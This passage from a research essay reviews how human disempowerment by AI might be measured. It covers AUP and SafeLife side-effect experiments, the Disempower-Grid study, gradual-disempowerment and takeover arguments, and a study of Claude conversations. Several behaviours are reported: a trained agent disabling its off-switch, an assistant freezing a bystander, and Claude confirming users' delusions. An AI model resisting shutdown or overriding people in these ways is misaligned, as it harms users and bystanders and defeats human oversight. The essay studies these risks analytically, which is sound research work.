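An agent that learned by trial and error, with 30 random auxiliary goals, failed only in Correction, where it disabled the switch. This failure shows the weakness of comparing an action with a single step of inaction. If the agent waited one step, it could still disable the switch afterward, so disabling it at once hardly changed its AUs. To address this, Turner and colleagues gave some agents a perfect model of the world so that they could compare outcomes several steps ahead.

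Turner later tried his redesigned formula, which penalizes gains in the agent's ability to earn its own reward, in the same world. The earlier agent disabled the switch at any λ up to 1, while the redesigned agent disabled it only at λ up to 0.125. Above 1, the earlier agent left the switch alone only because it no longer tried to reach the goal in any of the worlds. Reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary AU to zero, so the agent receives a reward of 1 and a penalty of about λ.

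The redesigned formula doesn't penalize finishing, which makes its result more encouraging. But no agent in Correction can both reach the goal and accept shutdown, so an agent that never did anything would also pass the test. Turner left open whether the formula leads to mild but useful behaviour in richer worlds.

When the discount factor was low, the penalty discouraged movement itself, because the agent's AUs then depended mainly on its immediate surroundings. When λ was small, the agent again pushed the crate into the corner.

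The researchers also tested AUP against relative reachability, a method from Krakovna and her co-authors that penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder to reach. They report that AUP compared favourably. But the two methods differed in several ways. Relative reachability counted only losses, measured them against prolonged inaction, treated each state as a separate goal, and used a λ of 0.2 instead of AUP's 0.67. Counting only losses can lead an agent to disable its off-switch, and comparing with prolonged inaction can lead it to put the vase back. AUP's advantage may therefore come from its baseline and its use of absolute value, so the comparison is weak evidence that random goals are better than a list of states.

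None of these scores measures what the human in the grid can do, even in Damage, where a collision removes the human altogether.

### One auxiliary goal in SafeLife

SafeLife, the test suite used in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, has billions of states, whereas the small grids have dozens. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent can disturb a pattern just by walking up to it, and the disturbance may then spread. The agent earns reward for creating grey cells in marked places or for removing red cells, but its reward doesn't depend on green cells. The researchers score its side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with those that would have been there without the agent.

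Learning the AUs for random goals over complete states would take far too long in such a world. The researchers instead let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress each scene into a single number. The only auxiliary goal was to make this number high. They trained a second network for a million steps to learn the AU for that goal, then trained the agent on its task with the AUP penalty for another 3.9 million steps in most of the tests. The table compares this agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

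| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells nearby | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create grey cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

It is surprising that one arbitrary goal protected so many green cells, although this fits Turner's expectation that AUs for different goals rise and fall together. The size of the effect is less certain. When the researchers varied the settings on the first task, the standard version caused just over half as many side effects as the unpenalized agent, instead of 28% as many. Using four or eight auxiliary goals didn't bring the improvement that extra goals had brought in the small grids. They also tested each agent on the levels it had trained on, usually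 eight. Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, although the AUP agent still caused fewer than the unpenalized one.

A simpler method, which penalizes every cell that differs from its starting value, caused fewer side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks but earned less reward. It usually earned no reward in the last task, where cells appear whatever the agent does. Human societies also change constantly, so a measure that treated every change in them as damage would be useless.

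### What a bystander loses

SafeLife has no other actors whose abilities could change, but Disempower-Grid, the test suite in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), does. In it, a user and a bystander each walk towards a goal square, and a new goal appears whenever one of them arrives. An assistant learns to help the user by moving boxes that block the way. Its training neither rewards nor penalizes it for what happens to the bystander.

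The researchers measure the bystander's "effective empowerment", which is the information that the bystander's actions carry about where it will be three steps later. Standard empowerment assumes the most informative way of choosing actions, whereas effective empowerment takes the bystander's way of choosing as given. For a one-step example, suppose someone picks at random between staying put and moving in four directions. In an open space, the five actions lead to five different squares, which gives log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. If boxes block three of the directions, four of the five actions leave the person in the same place, and the figure falls to about 0.7 bits. If the assistant freezes the person, it is 0.

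The loss is the difference between two totals:

loss = Σ γᵗ E(t, random assistant) − Σ γᵗ E(t, trained assistant)

E is the bystander's effective empowerment at step t, and the sums run over an episode of 50 steps. Under the reference policy, the assistant acts at random in the same layout. If the loss is positive, Yang and colleagues say the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

They also prove a theorem about when this happens. An action is a trade-off if it increases the user's future empowerment and reduces the bystander's, compared with what the random assistant would do. By the theorem, the bystander loses overall if the trained assistant chooses enough extra trade-offs that the total loss from them exceeds the bystander's other gains. For example, if six extra trade-offs each reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.5, the total loss is at least 3, and if the other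 gains are at most 2, the net loss is at least 1. The theorem mostly restates its conditions, which already require the losses to exceed the gains. But it does draw attention to the assistant's choices, because a doorway that the assistant could block does no harm if the assistant never blocks it.

Yang and colleagues generated 100 random layouts on a five-by-five grid for each of four kinds of assistant. They trained every assistant once to maximize the user's empowerment and once to infer the user's goal and help achieve it. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

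| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The most capable assistant produced both the lowest and the highest figures. When it was trying to infer the user's goal, it often froze a bystander who moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The assistant trained to empower the user assumed that the bystander moves at random when it calculated the user's prospects, so it had less reason to stop those movements. The researchers also suggest that an assistant able to move any box has more ways to help the user without obstructing the bystander. A more capable assistant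 is therefore not always worse for bystanders, and the choice of objective matters more as the assistant's abilities grow.

The percentages include any loss above zero, however small. If an assistant's effect on the bystander were pure chance, the bystander would lose in about half the layouts. Only the 96% figure is far above half, and the two lowest figures suggest that bystanders usually did no worse than with a random assistant. The layouts are also not typical of shared spaces, because the program that generates them starts the user in a confined position with boxes alongside.

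Using a random assistant as the reference also affects what counts as a loss. In one layout, a box traps the bystander in a corner from the start, and the trained assistant leaves it there because moving it never helps the user. A random assistant might move the box by accident, so the trained assistant appears to disempower the bystander, even though the bystander has lost nothing compared with having no assistant.

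In a separate test, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 layouts with keys. In 106 of them, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander reached its goals more often and the user less often. Yang and colleagues chose to weight the two equally, and the experiment doesn't show whether the bystander's gain was worth the user's loss.

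We also can't simply read these results as changes in attainable utility. In simulations by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, empowerment and a score based on goal attainment agreed on the best state only about half the time. They also show that information alone isn't enough to distinguish a working control panel from one with its wires swapped so that every button produces the wrong result. The buttons determine what happens on both panels, but someone who trusts the labels on the miswired one never gets what they want.

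Yang and colleagues' method of estimating empowerment has another problem. Their program simulates the next three steps with every other actor, including the assistant, moving at random. The estimate therefore reflects the boxes that the assistant has already moved but not what the assistant would do next. If an assistant always blocked the door when the bystander approached, the estimate would not show the harm until the assistant was in the way.

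### A robot that opens a door

Heitzig and Potham tested their measure as a robot's objective in another small grid. A simulated person wants to reach a square behind a locked door that only the robot can open. The robot doesn't know which square the person wants, so it treats every open square as a possible goal and tries to increase the person's long-term power. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

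Moving away is the most impressive step, because a robot standing in the doorway would have left the person as confined as before. The researchers didn't reward any of these steps individually. If opening the door doubles the number of squares the person can reliably reach, their individual power rises by about 1 bit, ignoring delays. That increase was enough for the robot to learn the whole sequence.

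The test was easy in several ways. The grid had only one person, so nobody else could lose from the robot's help. In training, the simulated person followed the behaviour model the robot used to predict them, so the model couldn't be wrong. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper announced a companion paper on estimating the measure at scale and testing it empirically, but the companion paper doesn't seem to have appeared yet.

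### From a grid to a society

These experiments rely on conditions that are easy to guarantee in a simulation but usually impossible to guarantee elsewhere. The next table lists six of them. An error is "up" if it makes people appear to keep more power than they do, and "down" if it makes them appear to keep less.

| Assumption | What replaces it in a society | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing is possible and harmless | Business as usual, with AI already in use | Usually up |
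| The agent can learn the best possible values | A model of what people would manage to do | Up if the model assumes ideal choices |
| The world can start again | One history, plus comparisons between places or dates | Up for rare disasters, otherwise unpredictable |
| The state is visible | An incomplete model of the world | Unpredictable, but up if someone hides a loss |
| Other actors are few and don't adapt | Billions of people, firms and AI systems that respond to each other | Unpredictable |
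| The trained system pursues its reward | A system whose aims training has shaped in unknown ways | Unpredictable |

In most of the AUP grids, an agent that does nothing leaves everything as it would otherwise have been. Societies have no equivalent action, so analysts would probably compare a new AI system with business as usual. As in the example where human power fell from 10 to 3, this comparison leaves out losses that would have happened anyway, including any that existing AI systems are already causing. It can also overstate losses, as with the bystander in the corner, if business as usual helps people more than doing nothing would.

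Agents in the small grids could learn the best possible values because they could practise thousands of times. In SafeLife, learning one simple auxiliary goal took a million steps, and more complicated goals were harder to learn. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) avoids the problem by replacing these values with scores from a group of overseers, but its method is for controlling AI agents and doesn't measure what people can achieve.

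For people, the best possible values already overstate power, and estimating them from noisy data would make this worse, because the highest estimate tends to be an overestimate. If ten careers would each be worth 5 to someone, and our estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 6.5 on average. A model of people's actual behaviour avoids this error, but it can underestimate people by leaving out solutions they would discover.

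Researchers can also restart a simulated world from the same state. Yang and colleagues could put a random assistant and a trained one in identical layouts, and training each assistant took about three minutes. We can't rerun a society's history, but we can compare regions that adopt an AI system with regions that don't. The regions may already have differed, though, and the system may affect both groups. The comparison can exaggerate the overall loss if the system moves jobs and political influence from one region to another, and it can miss the loss entirely if the system weakens people everywhere.

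Rare disasters cause a more predictable error. Suppose each deployment of a certain kind of AI has a 0.5% chance of permanently disempowering people. A hundred independent deployments would pass without a disaster about 61% of the time, and an estimate based only on that record would put the risk at zero. In a simulation, researchers can run more episodes, including ones that end badly. An AUP agent can still make serious mistakes while it is learning, as the SafeLife researchers point out, but in a game restarting the level undoes them.

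Calculating power in a society also requires a description of the state of the world, including the actors, what each of them can do, and what would follow. Language models could write such descriptions, but a plausible description can easily be wrong. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to turn written situations into formal models that a planning program could use. For nine simple games with known rules, 134 of the 135 results passed the mechanical checks, but only 28 of those exactly matched the reference. The average structural agreement was 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the main error was adding structure that the reference didn't contain.

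Some of this disagreement may be harmless, since two sensible models can divide the same situation into different states. But as with the wallpaper colours, the division alone can change a person's score. The score also falls if the model omits some of the person's options. Djaffal and colleagues also found that adding the country's name to a description changed the structure most of the language models produced. An international comparison could therefore show differences in power that come from the model's assumptions about each country. Hidden information is more likely to raise the score, since people under secret surveillance seem to have all the options they had before.

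The experiments also simplify how other actors behave. In Disempower-Grid, the user and the bystander follow fixed path-planning rules, and the bystander keeps trying to reach its goal however often the assistant obstructs it. Real bystanders would complain, find another route or get an assistant of their own, and a measure that ignores these responses underestimates people's power. Firms and other AI systems respond too, and ignoring their responses can lead to an overestimate. For example, if one company's assistant reserves all the convenient meeting rooms, other companies may deploy assistants that book even earlier, until people without an assistant can't get a room at all. We can't tell in advance which error will be larger.

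Li and Dennis trained agents in a cooking game with partners that occasionally acted against them, and the agents learned to give others less power over their results. This is a useful precaution in case a partner fails. But all the agents shared the same reward and could see the complete state of the game, conditions very different from those among competitors. Heitzig and Potham say that tests in large environments with real people are crucially needed.

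Turner disputes the remaining assumption, that a trained system pursues its reward, in the note he added to his posts. In his later view, a reward is more like a setting that determines how strongly each experience changes the system. Training strengthens some ways of behaving and weakens others, and the resulting system need not pursue reward at all.

This objection hardly affects the small grids, where the program simply chooses the action it calculates to have the highest value. It matters more for neural networks, and a result from SafeLife hints at why. An agent that perfectly maximized its task reward minus a penalty could never earn more task reward than one that perfectly maximized the task reward alone. Yet in the last SafeLife task, the AUP agent earned 11% more. The researchers suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn its task. If so, the penalty helped the agent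 earn task reward during training, even though the formula trades the two off against each other.

Predicting an AI's behavior from its reward function could make an estimate of human power too high or too low. Suppose developers train an AI with a penalty for reducing people's abilities, and analysts assume it will avoid doing so everywhere. If it has only learned to avoid the kinds of loss that occurred in training, their estimate will be too high. The estimate will be too low if they assume that an AI trained to make money will take every opportunity to gain power for that purpose, when it has actually learned to follow instructions and stop when asked. The measure should therefore use predictions based on how the system behaves, including in situations unlike its training, rather than on the reward function its developers wrote.

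## What can be measured in real societies

No statistical office has the data to calculate how capable every resident of a country is of attaining every goal they might have. Researchers therefore have to use proxies that rise and fall with people's abilities, and they need to decide which kind of power they want to measure before choosing them.

### Power to and power over

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, from power-over, the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Attainable utility is a form of power-to.

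The distinction matters because an actor can gain power-to without anyone losing, as with the medical AI whose cures also help its patients, while domination, which Bales defines as illegitimate power over someone, always has a victim. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power concerns power-to, since money and technology help with almost any goal, so concluding directly from it that people will lose power confuses the two meanings.

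AI's gains would come at people's expense only if something else were also true, and Bales describes two possibilities. AI systems might use their new abilities to control people, either to exploit their labour or to stop them from interfering. The systems would have to be strong enough to control people but still weak enough to benefit from human labour or be threatened by human resistance. Force would also have to work better than cooperation. Alternatively, AI systems might take land, energy and other resources that people need. They could do this without controlling anybody, but they would probably take enough to ruin people's lives only if their goals were vast or if very many systems each took a little. Bales considers the case for expecting such vast goals speculative.

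He also distinguishes domination from two other kinds of disempowerment. "Incapacitation" is the loss of the ability to build a good life from day to day, and would lower people's AU for goals such as food, housing and friendship. "Disenfranchisement" is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilization, and could leave those everyday AUs unchanged. For example, people might keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy without consulting them. Domination might not lower any AU as long as the dominant AI did not use its power. A survey of living standards would therefore detect incapacitation but could easily miss disenfranchisement and domination.

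### Why institutions have served people

Bales focuses on AI systems that seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose power even if no AI system tried to take it.

Their argument starts with why institutions serve people. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. But institutions also depend on people to function, and Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A coffee company needs customers with money, and most of them have money because some other company needs their work. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did all this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments would have much less reason to keep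 people healthy, educated and content, even if no laws changed. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that are funded by oil revenue and can neglect their citizens.

Nobody has to intend this result. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Using one institution to repair another can also backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy things again, but they now rely on the government for that income, and it no longer depends on them.

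Kulveit and colleagues don't say in what order people would lose their abilities, but their mechanism suggests that people would first lose the abilities that depend entirely on somebody needing their cooperation.

In the economy, the thing to measure is workers' ability to bargain by refusing to work. Suppose a port earns 100 a day, and a ten-day strike would stop it completely. The strike would cost the port 1,000, so the dockers can demand a lot. If automated cranes can handle 90% of the cargo, the same strike costs only 100. The dockers' AU for higher pay has dropped sharply, although their present pay hasn't changed. Wages can even be misleading. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before it is complete. Young people might lose opportunities sooner, because employers have little reason to train them for work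 they expect AI to take over.

In culture, people would probably first lose some of their ability to reach an audience and earn a living from their own work, since AI can produce songs and stories more cheaply and tailor them to each listener. Their ability to influence what others value might decline next. Meanwhile, audiences would find entertainment more easily than ever. Kulveit and colleagues also expect a safeguard against harmful movements to weaken. In the past, a movement that ruined its followers eventually ran out of them, but AI systems could keep spreading its ideas without any human followers.

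In the state, citizens would probably first lose the ability to stop a government from doing something unpopular. Citizens can protest or withhold taxes, and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd. None of this would constrain a government with automated police and plenty of revenue from AI companies. Elections might continue, but the winners would rely on AI systems to draft laws, interpret them and carry them out. Citizens might still be pleased with the government, because crime was low and passports arrived the next day.

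All this assumes that AI keeps improving until it can replace people in nearly every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress. If progress stopped while ports and power stations still needed a few human specialists, those specialists would keep their bargaining power and might gain more.

### Richer but with less influence

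People might also gain from AI while their share of power shrinks. Bales points out that countries often find it cheaper to trade for another country's goods than to seize them by war. An AI that attacked people would risk retaliation, including from other AI systems allied with them, so it might prefer to pay them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could prosper in this way. They use "relative disempowerment" for cases where people stay wealthy but lose influence, and "absolute disempowerment" for cases where people struggle to meet even basic needs.

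Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income a year and people receive 60 of them. AI then raises production to 1,000, of which people receive 100. Their income rises by two-thirds, but their share falls from 60% to 10%. Their AU rises for things the economy can produce more of, such as clothes or medicines, but falls for things in fixed supply. If 100 plots of land by the sea are for sale and everyone bids the same fraction of their income, people get 60 plots before the change and 10 afterwards. Influence over a law is more like the land, because it depends on how much you can spend compared with your opponents.

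Whether people have become more powerful overall depends on how many goals of each kind the goal set contains. Growing food takes land and energy, so competition for these could eventually make necessities unaffordable. Relative disempowerment would then become absolute.

The argument from trade is also weakest for very capable AI systems, which is where people would most need it to be true. People can sell their labour only while AI systems have a use for it, and Bales notes that such systems would gain little from it. He adds that even peaceful trade can be a means of control, as critics say of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund.

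### A study of 1.5 million conversations

Most of the evidence on what AI is already doing to people is about individuals. Sharma, McCain and colleagues describe *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026) as the first large-scale study of disempowerment in real conversations with an AI assistant. They used language models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two were at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

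The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. For example, someone deciding whether to support a building project might wrongly come to believe that the forest on the site is scrubland. They might be pressured into ranking jobs above nature. Or they might ask an AI to write their comment to the council, and the comment might misstate their view. Because one can rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values, the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, and looked separately for signs that it had occurred.

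| What the classifiers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs of distorted value judgements | None found |

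These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort users' beliefs. In some of the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' delusions that people were persecuting them. In others, users sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had written and immediately regretted it. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of the total.

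The figures are rough. Over 95% of the main classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every correct answer except "severe". The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise. They expect signs of actual harm to be undercounted, because people who regret taking Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

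Users' satisfaction was a poor guide to whether a conversation might disempower them. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher proportion of positive ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Conversations with moderate or severe potential also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether this was because Claude, its users or the kind of user who leaves ratings had changed.

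The study doesn't measure attainable utility, because Sharma and colleagues explicitly define disempowerment by outcomes, not capacities. Under their definition, a prisoner who understands her situation and acts on her values is not situationally disempowered, even though most of her goals are out of reach, but the person whose comment misstated their view is situationally disempowered, even though they could have written a better one. The findings are more useful for the human behaviour model, since they give some idea of how people with a goal behave when an AI is available.

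The conversation data provide almost no evidence about the options people have. The researchers analysed each conversation by itself and left to future work the "structural" case, in which AI narrows the range of actions open to people. If AI took every entry-level job in a city, the residents might still have honest and helpful conversations with Claude about it. The study also doesn't compare outcomes with a world without the assistant, a comparison that is easy to make in Disempower-Grid but not for a real user. Someone whose delusion Claude confirmed might otherwise have found confirmation on a web forum, or talked to a friend who questioned the delusion.

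### Who writes the code

Figures on how much people use AI are far easier to collect. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged into its shared software in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This self-reported figure may be a good measure of how Anthropic's work has changed, but we can't infer from it whether the staff have lost any power.

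*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on an online forum, argues that people aren't necessarily disempowered if AI writes all their code, and that many will be glad of the help. To learn about their attainable utility, we would have to ask what they could achieve if they wanted different software, or if they had to work without AI.

The table compares two imaginary teams that each finished ten projects a quarter before they had AI.

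| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by AI | 80% | 80% |
| Projects finished per quarter with AI | 30 | 30 |
| Changes of plan that AI carries out as the team intended | 95% | 60% |
| Projects finished per quarter if the team has to stop using AI | 9 | 2 |

Both teams have the same usage figure and the same output. But Team B often can't get the software it wants when it changes its mind, and it has lost most of its ability to work without the model. That would matter if the supplier raised its prices, or if the team found a dangerous fault in the model and wanted to switch it off.

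An average can hide this loss. If the model has a 5% chance of becoming unavailable each quarter, Team A can expect to finish about 29.0 projects and Team B about 28.6. Both figures are nearly three times what the teams achieved before. A report on their abilities should therefore list separately the goals that require working without the AI, because dependence most reduces the teams' ability to achieve those goals.

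People can lose a skill without losing power. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. A sailor with a satellite receiver can usually reach more places, and more reliably, than one with a sextant. Losing the older skill lowers the sailor's AU only for voyages on which the receiver might fail.

### Indexes of influence

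Most indicators that researchers have proposed for whole societies have the same weakness as the code figure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. They leave open the question of how to distinguish helpful uses of AI from those that displace human influence. *Tracking AI Influence*, an online dashboard, collects figures on AI's role in the economy, culture and society. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose a measure of how much power different actors have to shape the AI ecosystem, but it doesn't measure what everyone else can achieve.

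*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, June 2026) proposed a "Cultural Human Influence Index", a weighted average of four components: the share of popular works made mainly by people, the share of distribution decisions made by people, how much people interact with each other instead of with AI, and the diversity of what AI produces and selects. With equal weights and scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the index would be 0.75. If AI came to make most films and songs and the first score fell to 0.1, the index would fall to 0.55.

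But the first score, the share of works by human authors, would fall just as far if millions of amateurs used AI to make the films they had always imagined as it would if three companies decided what everyone watched. Sahoo counts works and decisions instead of asking people because people won't notice cultural disempowerment if AI has shaped what they want. This is a good argument against relying on opinion surveys, but the share of works by human authors still doesn't measure what people are able to do.

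*AI amplified democratic backsliding an exploration* describes a pilot index on a narrower subject, which scores countries on how AI may worsen democratic decline. The ranking was almost always robust to changes in the weights and other choices, except when the researchers used a geometric average instead of an ordinary one. With a geometric average, a high score does less to make up for a low one. A country that scores 0.9 on one indicator and 0.1 on another has an ordinary average of 0.5, the same as a country with 0.5 on both, but its geometric average is only 0.3. The index also leaves out any indicator for which a country has no data, so a government could improve its position by not publishing its worst figures.

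Moon and Boudreaux come closer to measuring ability in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, their April 2026 report for RAND, an American research organization. They note that no widely accepted metrics exist for the erosion of human decision-making, and they propose tracking which coalitions can decide an outcome, how small those coalitions can be and who belongs to them.

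In a five-member planning committee that decides by majority, any of the ten possible coalitions of three can carry a decision. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of those coalitions consists entirely of people, but every coalition still needs at least one person. If AI takes a third seat, the AI systems can decide alone. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider setting a minimum human presence for important decisions and that organizations track that presence over time.

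Counting seats can still overstate human control. Moon and Boudreaux warn that AI may also gain power by choosing which options reach the people who decide. If an AI picks three of thirty planning applications for the committee to consider, the five human members can have little control even though they hold every vote. They would also have little control if they approved whatever the AI recommended.

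### Testing what people could still do

A more direct approach is to test the abilities themselves, for example by having people take back a decision they have handed to AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of influence with no realistic means of restoring it, so dependence on AI alone does not qualify. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary expertise and institutions. A town council could, for instance, allocate housing without AI for one month each year and record the delays and mistakes. A legal right to take over would be poor evidence by comparison, since the town with the rusted pumps had the right to go back to using them.

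Such tests are easiest where the least is at stake. A council can rehearse allocating houses, but a country can hardly rehearse running its power grid without the software that controls it. One council's success also doesn't show that all councils could switch at once, because it may have borrowed retired officials whom neighbouring councils would then need themselves.

Trials without the system can be smaller and safer. A hospital could have doctors write down a diagnosis in randomly chosen cases before they see the AI's answer, and then use both answers to treat the patient. Repeating this every year would show whether doctors were losing the skill, and comparing newly trained doctors with older ones might give an early warning. A one-day trial may overstate the loss, because doctors who had to work without AI for a long time would relearn some of what they had forgotten. A trial of only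 experienced doctors may understate it.

The test closest to the definition of attainable utility is whether outcomes change when people want something different. Researchers could randomly assign goals to volunteers and record how often they achieve them. Suppose 200 volunteers apply to an AI-run job centre, half assigned to seek training as electricians and half as nurses. If the centre offers 85 people in each group the training they seek, their wishes clearly matter. If it offers electrician training to 50 people in each group and nursing training to the other 50, their wishes make no difference, even though half of them get what they asked for.

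Because the researchers know each person's goal, they avoid the problem of not knowing whether a passenger who boards an inland train has made a mistake. But volunteers may not try very hard to achieve a goal that isn't theirs, and researchers can't randomly assign new political convictions to a country.

For a country, researchers could instead check whether laws change after public opinion does. Sahoo's worry about culture matters here, because if AI systems persuade people to want whatever the government already plans to do, laws will match opinion even though the public has no influence. Checking whether opinion or policy changed first would help, but not if the persuasion began before the policy was announced. Attainable utility is meant to detect this because it includes goals that people no longer have, but researchers can't observe anyone pursuing those goals.

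Interviews can fill some of the gaps. People can explain which options they no longer consider, whether they could refuse to use a system, and what happened when they last tried to overrule it. But they can't report losses they haven't noticed, and the users who rated Claude highly after adopting false beliefs would probably have spoken well of it in an interview.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests evidence such as whether people can predict how a system will behave and whether they notice planted errors. Suppose an AI recommends decisions on 1,000 benefit claims, and an auditor secretly inserts 40 plainly wrong recommendations. An official who rejects 36 of the 40 still has some control over the results, while one who rejects only two has very little, even though both signed every decision. A commenter on the post pointed out that planted errors mostly reveal the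 failures testers expect. Such tests can miss an official who sees the mistake but stays silent for fear of liability, or an organization that takes months to act on a correct warning.

A statistical office could combine such tests in a sample survey, much like the surveys used to estimate unemployment. If it could test 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of a person and a goal, it could estimate the average success rate to within about three percentage points. Many goals would be too expensive or too dangerous to test, so the survey would cover mainly everyday abilities. It also couldn't establish whether voters together can still remove a government that no longer needs their work or taxes. The best evidence that they can is a government losing an election and leaving office.
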